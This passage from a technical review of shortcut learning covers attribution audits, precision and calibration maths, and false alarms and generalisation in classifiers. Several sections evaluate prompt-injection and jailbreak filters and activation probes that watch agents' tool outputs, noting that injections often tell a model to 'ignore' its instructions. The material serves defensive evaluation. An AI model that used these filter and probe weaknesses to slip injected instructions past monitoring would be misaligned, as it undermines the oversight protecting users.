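A high value means that where the tested network departs from the baseline, it favours the regions that reveal the attribute.

Achara and colleagues trained networks on face photographs in which blond hair almost always went with women, and on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs almost always went with one sex. In each set, 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the pattern. With so few exceptions, the partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays. As they raised the share of exceptions to 40%, the correlation became negative for faces and fell to around zero for X-rays.

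They don't report a false-alarm rate, and the fall in correlation is the closest substitute. Their significance test also overstates significance because it shuffles regions as though they were independent. The maps come from a coarse grid (7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50) enlarged to the size of the image, so neighbouring regions have nearly the same values.

The presence of information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A simple classifier could read gender from the last layer of the balanced face network almost as well as from that of the biased one (AUCs of 0.972 and 0.982), yet the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst group.

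OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train a baseline. Someone who has both can already detect the shortcut by measuring worst-group accuracy, so OSCAR is mainly useful for locating the regions involved. It can also miss shortcuts that affect only some images, because it averages over a dataset. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises this problem for attribution audits that pool images, and notes that a shortcut may also change position between images.

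### Screening single predictions: counterfactual modality attribution

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, address single predictions by classifiers that receive both an image and a text. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, first uses generative models to find small edits to the image and text that change the classifier's answer. It then combines original and edited parts in all four ways and records *v*, the log-odds of the original answer. Three differences separate the contributions:

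image = *v*(original image only) − *v*(neither original)

text = *v*(original text only) − *v*(neither original)

interaction = *v*(both original) − *v*(original image only) − *v*(original text only) + *v*(neither original)

This separation shows when inputs are redundant. If the image and the text are each sufficient alone, as in the max example, the image contributes 1, the text contributes 1 and their interaction contributes −1. Shapley values would split the interaction equally between the image and the text, giving each a value of one half.

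The method compares the three contributions to a prediction with those for a reference set of inputs, and flags the prediction for review if its contributions are unusual. Hasić and colleagues planted a corner marker in 2% of digit images, a telltale line in 2% of the accompanying texts, and a hospital mark in 6% of chest X-rays with reports. They tested only cases where the classifier had followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence. The table gives the share of predictions flagged at each threshold, strictest first.

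| Inputs | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, image shortcut | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| X-rays, image shortcut | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| X-rays, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The samples were small, with at most 15 inputs per group for digits and 10 for X-rays. If none of 15 inputs causes a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With 10 inputs, it could be as high as 26%.

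The method also depends on the shortcut being rare. If most X-rays carried the hospital mark, relying on it would be normal for the classifier, and the method might flag nothing. It would therefore suit a search for occasional odd decisions better than a check for the near-universal cues that spoiled the detection benchmarks. The counterfactual edits helped show the reviewer where the shortcut was, but they added little to detection, since an existing method without them did almost equally well (AUC 0.985 compared with 0.987 on digits, and 1.000 for both on X-rays).

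### From dominance to spuriousness

Even a perfect attribution method could not identify a shortcut by itself. An attribution depends only on the network, the input and the baseline, but whether a feature is spurious also depends on how it relates to the label where people use the classifier. Suppose two hospitals run the same network on the same X-ray, and a mark in the corner still predicts the disease at only one of them. The attributions are identical, but the mark is a shortcut only at the hospital where it no longer predicts the disease. Attribution concentrated on a feature can therefore be evidence that the feature dominates the decision, but not that it is spurious.

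A feature can correctly receive high attribution even if it doesn't predict the label on its own. If *x*₁ is the label plus some noise and *x*₂ is the noise alone, the best classifier computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, using *x*₂ to remove the noise. Clark and colleagues note that a watermark covering part of an animal could help a classifier in the same way.

Three further kinds of evidence supply what attribution leaves out. A counterfactual test, with a placebo edit like the one for text detectors, shows more directly than attribution whether the decision depends on the feature, but it too establishes only reliance.

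Data in which the cue is absent or reversed show whether the reliance does harm, and the two can give very different answers. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays with a symbol for each of five conditions. The symbols appeared on about 90% of the training images and were correct on 90% of those. Integrated gradients highlighted the symbols. These are the average AUCs:

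| Test X-rays | Trained with symbols | Trained without symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Symbol on every positive case | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Symbol on every negative case | 0.001 | 0.865 |

Removing the symbols would have suggested that nothing was wrong, because the network had also learned the signs of disease. Reversing them showed that it followed the symbol whenever one was present. Testing without the cue therefore shows whether the classifier has learned a usable alternative, while testing with the cue reversed shows which feature determines the decision when the two conflict.

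It takes domain knowledge to judge whether such a reversal could happen in practice and whether the feature belongs to the task. Reversing the word "not" would also ruin a good sentiment classifier. A radiologist knows that doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, but no measurement on the network would reveal this. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that calling a signal spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

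### Is attribution still necessary?

If these tests provide the real evidence, an analyst might skip attribution and just run the tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) supports this objection mathematically. It considers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete (the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (if features act separately, each gets the attribution it would get alone). It proves that, for networks of realistic complexity, these methods cannot in general do better than random guessing at telling whether the output is sensitive to small changes to a feature of the given input.

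Even with a single feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how sensitive a function is at the input. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, both *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) and *g*(*x*) = *x*/2 rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But near *x* = 2, *f* is flat and *g* is still rising. A function that rises and then drops steeply back to zero at *x* = 2 would get an attribution of 0, despite being very sensitive there.

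The theorem covers the worst case over all functions a network could represent, and only for small changes to features that can take many values. It does not show that attribution usually fails to find a word or mark that is either present or absent, and the planted-token tests show that it can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice is still sound. Once an analyst has a specific question about a feature, changing that feature and running the network repeatedly can answer it better than attribution.

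Someone must think of a feature before testing for it, whereas attribution can reveal features nobody suspected. Nobody had suspected the blue padding around aeroplane pictures until Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the heatmaps for those pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that tables of attribution by image segment revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. Reading maps one at a time is much less practical, and *RoentMod* argues that experts would have to review large sets of them.

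Attribution is therefore useful for finding candidate cues, but unnecessary once there is a specific cue to test. A false lead, such as a conspicuous watermark that the network ignores, takes only an edit and another run of the network to rule out. The greater risk is that attribution misses a cue, especially blur, missing features or interchangeable features. Developers who use attribution should also search the data directly, with word counts or a classifier given only surface features, because those checks do not depend on what a heatmap highlights.

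## What does reliance on a few features do to false positives, precision and recall?

When a detector relies on a single cue, its errors depend on how often the cue occurs in each class and on how common the positive class is.

### A detector with one cue

Let the detector flag an input whenever the cue is present. If *r* is the share of positives that contain the cue and *f* is the share of negatives that contain it, then recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*. Precision also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of all inputs that are positive:

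precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table follows 100,000 inputs through a detector whose cue initially occurs in 95% of positives and 2% of negatives.

| Conditions | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of inputs are positive | 47,500 | 1,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 1% of inputs are positive | 950 | 1,980 | 95% | 32% |
| 1% positive, and the cue spreads to 10% of negatives | 950 | 9,900 | 95% | 9% |
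| 1% positive, the cue is in 10% of negatives and only 60% of positives | 600 | 9,900 | 60% | 6% |

The first drop, from 98% to 32%, happens because there are now 99 negatives for every positive. A detector that used only core features would suffer the same drop if it had the same recall and false positive rate. The later drops happen because the link between the cue and the label has changed, as it might if a word that only abusive users wrote became ordinary slang.

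Writing precision as odds separates the two effects:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*r* / *f*)

The ratio *r*/*f* starts at 47.5, with the cue in 95% of positives and 2% of negatives. It falls fivefold, to 9.5, when the cue spreads to 10% of negatives. When the cue then drops to 60% of positives, the ratio falls only to 6. Precision is therefore most sensitive to small increases in how often a rare cue appears among negatives.

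Accuracy barely reflects this. With 1% positives and the original cue frequencies, the detector is right 98% of the time, even though two-thirds of its alarms are false. A detector that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

### Eleven cues instead of one

Now take a detector that looks for 11 cues and flags an input if at least six are present. Each cue is much weaker than the one above, occurring in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. If the cues are independent, the chance that a negative has six or more is

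Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cues out of 11. The result is about 1.2%, and by the same calculation recall is about 98.8%.

Suppose one cue then spreads to 80% of negatives, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes at all.

| Detector | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Precision before, 1% positive | Precision after, 1% positive |
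|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of these cues alone | 20% | 80% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Majority of 11 cues | 1.2% | 2.8% | 46% | 27% |

The voting detector also loses precision, but less, because its other ten cues usually outvote the bad one. The single-cue detector's precision falls to the base rate, no better than flagging inputs at random.

This calculation assumes that the cues are independent within each class, so that among negatives, for example, finding one cue does not make another more likely. Real cues often have a common cause. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, dozens of image regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so a vote among them would amount to counting one cue many times. If all 11 cues always appeared together, the vote would have the same false positive rates as the single-cue detector, 20% and then 80%. Even with independent cues, the vote protects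 less when several cues change at once. If three of the 11 spread to 80% of negatives, the false positive rate rises to 12.7%.

A network trained on data with many useful cues may still not combine them, because gradient starvation can leave it closer to the single-cue detector.

### When precision stays high and recall is low

A cue can also appear almost only in positives but be missing from most of them. If it occurs in 30% of positives and 0.01% of negatives, a detector that relies on it alone has 97% precision at a base rate of 1%, but misses 70% of positives.

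Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested filters for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. One filter, included for comparison, was an extreme case because it used only a fixed list of keywords and patterns. On the main test set, it flagged no harmless prompts, so its precision was 100%, but it flagged only 3.5% of the attacks. On a separate set of 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts, it flagged 337, or 23%. Its perfect precision on the main test set depended on the keywords being rare in the harmless prompts there.

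When a cue for the negative class spreads to positives, recall falls but the false positive rate does not rise. For example, the detectors that treated line breaks as a sign of a human author would miss more machine-written text if more of it contained line breaks.

### Confidence and calibration

A detector that uses one yes-or-no cue can output only two scores. If it has learned from balanced data with the original frequencies, it should give a 98% probability of "positive" when the cue is present and 5% when it is absent. These probabilities match how often examples are positive in similar data, so the detector is well calibrated.

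The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts *N* predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in bin *k*. The single-cue detector has an ECE of zero on data like its training data. If the cue spreads to 10% of negatives and drops to 60% of positives, with the classes still balanced, its ECE rises to 0.21. Most of the error comes from inputs without the cue, which the detector calls negative with 95% confidence although it is right about only 69% of them. Calibration measured on an ordinary test set therefore cannot rule out a shortcut.

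Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, found that language models can have low calibration error while apparently relying on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text-classification tasks. Following Du and colleagues, they looked for predictions whose most important words were also among the 5% of words most strongly tied to the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions met this test, and every model had an expected calibration error of 0.01. The count overstates shortcut use because it includes predictions that rely on words such as "President" in stories about world affairs, which are often genuine evidence of the topic.

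They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures support this poorly. On a question classification task, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions (97.4%) and by far the worst ECE (0.39). Some of the two-class results are also hard to believe. On sentences from film reviews, BERT's ECE was 0.44 although its F1 score was about 0.92. For that, a classifier would have to be right almost every time while giving its predictions probabilities barely above 50%.

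### Can a higher threshold remove the false alarms?

Changing the threshold cannot separate true alarms from false ones in the single-cue detector, because every input with the cue gets the same score and any threshold flags either all of them or none. An operator who knows that only 1% of inputs are positive can correct that score from 98% to 32%, but the corrected score is still the same for true and false alarms.

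A higher threshold can reduce false positives if the classifier has also learned a core feature. Suppose the shortcut adds 3 to an input's score and the core feature adds 2. A harmless input with the shortcut scores 3, and a positive with both features scores 5, so a threshold of 4 separates them. But the classifier then misses a positive without the shortcut, which scores only 2.

Shire and Kim's trained filters behaved more like the first case. Their best one, built on DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions. Shire and Kim had selected these prompts because they mentioned security, instructions or related topics, so 31% is not an estimate of the false positive rate in ordinary use. A second person checked the labels of 200 prompts from the full set of 1,472 and disagreed with the first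 labeller about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case, so wrong labels explain little of the result.

The scores on that full set clustered at the extremes. In one training run, 63% of the harmless prompts scored at most 0.1 and 32% scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the 872 public prompts. The lowest flagging rate that met the F1 condition averaged 22.6% over five training runs.

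Recalibration didn't help either. Temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's underlying scores by a positive constant to make its probabilities less extreme, reduced the DeBERTa filter's ECE from 0.011 to 0.005 but left its false positive rate unchanged. It can't change that rate at a threshold of 0.5, because a probability is above 0.5 only when the score is positive, and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the score's sign.

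They also calculated the filter's precision at different base rates, using its error rates on the main test. Precision was 89% when one prompt in ten was an attack and 7% when one in 1,000 was. These figures assume that harmless traffic resembles the harmless half of the test set. Slightly more prompts about security would lower precision. For example, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts has a precision of about 45% when 1% of all prompts are attacks. If 5% of harmless prompts discuss security and the filter flags 31% of those, precision falls to about 27%.

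*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a case where a stricter threshold did help. In the paper, language-model agents read emails, files and web pages through software tools. A linear probe on the agent's internal activations checks each tool output and sends suspicious ones to a slower second check, so every false alarm adds delay.

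Developers usually train such probes on simulated attacks, using other moments from the same conversations as negatives. As a result, attacks differ from negatives in where they occur in the conversation and how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and text length reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test, almost as high as the probes' own scores.

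Kale and Vishwanath measured the false alarms this causes by comparing each attack with three harmless versions of the same moment. The figures are medians across six open models, at a threshold of 0.5 and in applications that also appeared in training.

| Harmless version | Flagged by the standard probe | Flagged after adding matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| The same moment without the injected text | 80% | 17% |
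| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The matched negatives added to the training data were examples of the first two kinds. No probe was trained on the third kind, and false alarms on it fell least.

If 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check. At most 10,000 of those 315,000 would contain an attack, so the probe's precision would be at most 3.2%. With matched negatives, it would send 74,000, and its precision would be at most 13.5%.

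Kale and Vishwanath then raised the threshold until the probes flagged only 1% of normal outputs in the training applications. The standard probe still caught 79% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, and its false positive rate on harmless notices in the attack's formatting fell from 98% to 22%. The probe had learned something about the injected text as well as its position and formatting, so most successful attacks still scored higher than their harmless counterparts. With matched negatives, the probe caught 95% of those attacks and flagged 2% of the notices. Raising the threshold can therefore hide much of a shortcut's effect when the classifier has a second source of evidence, but the operator has to set the threshold on harmless data from real use.

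### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Some well-known false positives of this kind come from toxic-comment classifiers. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that these classifiers tended to treat words for social groups, such as "gay", as signs of toxicity. In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers were also more likely to label African American English as offensive.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) tested two versions of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google, on 77,000 short sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms. Half the sentences for each term were toxic. When all the sentences contained the same term, the classifier ranked the toxic ones above the harmless ones fairly well. It was much worse at ranking harmless sentences with "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual" below toxic sentences without the term, as one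 would expect if the word simply added to the score of any sentence that contained it. A single threshold for all comments then produces extra false positives among those that mention the group. The later version had less of this bias but still had some.

Measuring the false positive rate on real text is harder, because someone has to decide which comments are harmless. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) used tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned social groups, on the assumption that politicians would not post toxic content. Any tweet the classifier flagged counted as a false positive. This method avoids labelling by hand, but it overstates the false positive rate if some of the tweets were toxic.

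*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined text written by a language model and found "gay" in 4.1% of the passages that Perspective API flagged, compared with 0.7% of all passages. A passage with the word was therefore about six times as likely to be flagged as an average one. Some of these flags were correct. One of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and the rest unclear. The higher flagging rate is evidence of a bias, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate.

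A remedy for one shortcut can increase false positives. Counterfactually augmented data consist of training examples that people have edited slightly to reverse the label, for instance by turning a hateful post into a harmless one. Training on these examples teaches a classifier to rely on the words that changed, which in hate speech are often identity terms. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) examined whether classifiers trained this way wrongly flag harmless posts that mention a group. Among its hate speech classifiers, one trained on edited examples had the highest false positive rate. The posts at risk of being wrongly flagged include those in which people report hate speech they have received.

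More recent filters for chatbots have the same weakness with other words. PHTest is a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran 13 filters on it in *Safety Reconstructed*. WildGuard, one of the most accurate filters in their other tests, wrongly flagged 23% of these requests. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72%, while the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 2%.

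### Harmless sentences that contain "ignore"

Many prompt injections tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, so "ignore" is a good cue in training data, but the word also appears in harmless text. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test called NotInject to measure how often filters flag harmless text because of such trigger words, a fault it calls over-defence.

They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of ordinary prompts, and selected those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that did not belong, leaving 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. Since none of the sentences is an attack, any that a classifier flags is a false positive.

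| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as a filter | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

Most of these filters raised more false alarms on sentences with three trigger words than on sentences with one. Part of the increase may come from the subject matter, because technical requests make up 16 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 41 of those with three.

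Trigger words don't explain all the errors. PromptGuard also flagged about 73% of the harmless prompts in two ordinary test sets. ProtectAIv2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, because it flagged 14% of those ordinary prompts but 43% of NotInject. A low false positive rate means little without the matching recall figure. Llama Guard 3 has almost no false alarms here, but it also caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests.

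Li and Liu also found that ProtectAIv2 classified the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack and gave "ignore" far more attention weight than any other word. This is only one example, and attention weights are weak evidence without a counterfactual test.

### Retraining on harmless sentences

Li and Liu used the filter itself to find the words that needed correcting. Their method, Mitigating Over-defense for Free (MOF), has four steps:

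1. Train a filter in the usual way on harmless prompts and attacks.
2. Give it every entry in its tokenizer's vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment cannot be an attack, so any that the filter flags is a biased token.
3. Have a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences that contain one, two or three of these tokens.
4. Add the sentences to the training data and train a new filter from the beginning.

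The resulting filter, InjecGuard, flagged 12.7% of NotInject, compared with 35.7% for the same filter without steps 2 to 4. Recall on attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing filter on the new sentences, instead of starting again, only reduced its false alarms to 31.9%, as we would expect from gradient starvation.

The number of added sentences sets a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

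| Added sentences | False positives on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy. That average gives false alarms and missed attacks fixed weights, but an operator's choice should depend on how common attacks are and how much harm each type of error does.

For comparison, they applied the word-based method of Wang, Sridhar and colleagues to the same filter. It reduced false positives on NotInject about as much, to 13.3%, but recall fell to 65.5%. "Ignore" is evidence of an attack in many contexts, so a filter that stops using it will miss some attacks. Training on harmless sentences that contain the word can instead teach the filter to consider the context.

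NotInject is a favourable test of this method because the same language model wrote both the test sentences and the added training sentences, using the same prompt and pattern of one to three trigger words. InjecGuard's low false-positive rate could partly reflect the similarity between the two sets.

Shire and Kim's results suggest that retraining a filter on harmless prompts can reduce false positives on similar prompts but not on others. They retrained their DeBERTa filter with 419 harmless prompts about security. False positives fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts they had written in a similar way, but barely changed on prompts from public collections, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. They didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which might have worked better.

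They also found that vocabulary explained only part of the remaining errors. The filter flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction pattern, such as asking the model to play a character, and 25% of those that did not. A list of biased words would not capture such a pattern.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) placed trigger words from NotInject in harmless requests to six kinds of application, such as travel booking and stock trading. InjecGuard flagged 98% to 100% of the requests in five of them and 0.88% in the sixth, Python programming. These figures need checking before they are read as a complete failure of the remedy. The rate for both films and stocks was 99.12%, which adds up to exactly 100% with the rate for Python, as would happen if someone had swapped the labels in one of the files. Fmops, another filter in the test, flagged none of the requests,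 although it had flagged about 94% of NotInject.

### False alarms in newer filters

Lek and colleagues repeated NotInject in September 2026 with eight filters, most of them newer than those in the original test.

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
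| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Granite shows a large increase in false alarms. Its average confidence in them also rose with the number of trigger words, from 61% to 71%. Most of the other differences are a few sentences out of 113. Even a filter with no false alarms in 113 sentences could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

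The improvement over 2024 is smaller than it looks. These filters mainly detect harmful requests and responses, such as instructions for violence, so they are less likely to flag text for containing "ignore" than filters that detect prompt injections. ShieldGemma's false-positive rates of zero are also easy to achieve by rarely flagging anything, and two of its three sizes averaged an F1 of only about 0.35 on tests with harmful content.

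That explanation does not apply to LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own filter. It is a generative classifier that hides parts of a prompt and chooses the label, safe or unsafe, that lets it reconstruct them better. In those tests, it had the highest average F1 (0.85) and the lowest average ECE of the 13 filters (0.088, compared with 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard). But it flagged 12% of the harmless requests in PHTest, more than the two Llama Guard models did. Lek and colleagues also used the same trained weights to predict the label directly and found a lower F1. They did not report false alarms for that version, so it is unknown whether the generative method prevents them.

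False alarms can also occur without trigger words. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 prompt-injection filters on 339 harmless outputs of the kind software tools return to an agent. Liu produced these outputs by replaying the correct steps for 97 simulated tasks, such as paying a bill, with no attack present.

| Filter | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm |
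|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input that Liu tried, so these results also apply to Li and Liu's retraining method. PIGuard scored a message saying only that a password had been updated as almost certainly an attack. The flagged tool outputs contained no instructions, so neither the word "ignore" nor an instruction pattern can explain why they were flagged. Something about their form may be responsible, since ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails.

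The last column shows why a modest false positive rate can make an agent unusable. If a task produces *k* tool outputs and the filter has a false positive rate *f* with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. For an average of 3.5 outputs per task and a false positive rate of 30%, this chance is 71%, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2. A filter that blocks flagged outputs would stop more than two-thirds of these tasks even without an attacker.

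## How much performance is lost outside the training distribution?

Harmless sentences that contain "ignore" expose one kind of error on unfamiliar text. To measure the overall loss of accuracy, researchers can build a test set in which the cue points to the wrong label, score each group of examples separately, or test on a dataset left out of training. These methods change the data in different ways and so can give very different figures for the same classifier.

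### Test sets that reverse the cue

The standard example comes from natural language inference, the task covered by the SNLI and MNLI datasets. To make each sentence pair, crowd workers received the first sentence and wrote a second one to fit a given label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. Without the first sentence, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which would score 34.3% and 35.4%. The crowd workers had often written contradictions using negation or words such as "sleeping", and had often made sentences neutral by adding a reason or purpose.

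Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers that see both sentences rely on these cues by dividing the test sets into "easy" examples, which the baseline got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three neural networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. Examples with odd wording or doubtful labels would also tend to end up in the hard set, which may explain part of the gap.

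In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) reversed a cue found in MNLI's training data. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second sentence usually follows from the first. The training data contain 2,158 examples of this pattern and only 261 exceptions. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, so a network could classify them correctly using another shortcut, without learning anything about word order.

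Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In half of the pairs, the second sentence does not follow from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The table compares their results for BERT with results for newer models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on a small part of MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o instructions but no examples, and reported only an overall HANS score.

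| Model | MNLI | HANS overall | HANS, cue correct | HANS, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84% | 55% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 92.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 91% | 82% | – | – |

BERT's overall HANS score is close to chance because it combines near-perfect accuracy where the cue is correct with 12% accuracy where the cue is wrong. The newer fine-tuned models did much better where the cue is wrong, but their accuracy on those cases was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

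Guessing gives about 33% accuracy on MNLI and 50% on HANS, so the raw scores are not directly comparable. GPT-4o achieved about 86% of the possible improvement over guessing on MNLI and 64% on HANS, while BERT achieved 76% and 4% in Min and colleagues' runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models may do better.

Fine-tuning may matter as well as the strength of the model. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on sentences with the nouns deleted, which should often make the right answer impossible to work out. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3. The remaining words can include genuine evidence, such as a negation, so not all of the 72% comes from shortcuts. The pattern did not hold on RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind, where RoBERTa kept 19% and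 the prompted models kept 17% to 48%.

### Accuracy in the worst group

HANS shows how a classifier behaves when the cue is wrong, but the loss in practice also depends on how often that happens. If *q*_g is the share of group *g* in the new data and *a*_g is the classifier's accuracy on that group, then

accuracy = Σ *q*_g × *a*_g

Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time when the shortcut agrees with the label and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its accuracy is 97% if the minority groups make up 5% of the data, 79.5% if they make up half, and 62% if they make up 95%. As long as only the groups' shares of the data change, accuracy cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest *a*_g.

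Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those data, so a 40% error rate in that group would lower the average by about half a point.

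In the same paper, average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. A much heavier penalty on large weights lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. On MNLI, with groups defined by the label and the presence of negation words, standard training reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Standard training did even worse when Li and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds in 2025.

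Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone knows the shortcut and labels it in every test example. Accuracy could also fall below the worst-group figure if new pictures within a group differ from the old ones, for example because they come from a new camera or show a new species.

### Leaving a whole dataset out

A leave-one-dataset-out test can be run without knowing what the shortcut is. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used this test on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information.

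Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with testing on datasets left out of training. Five-fold cross-validation divides the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. For the other test, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, trained on 16 of the resulting 17 and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

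| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
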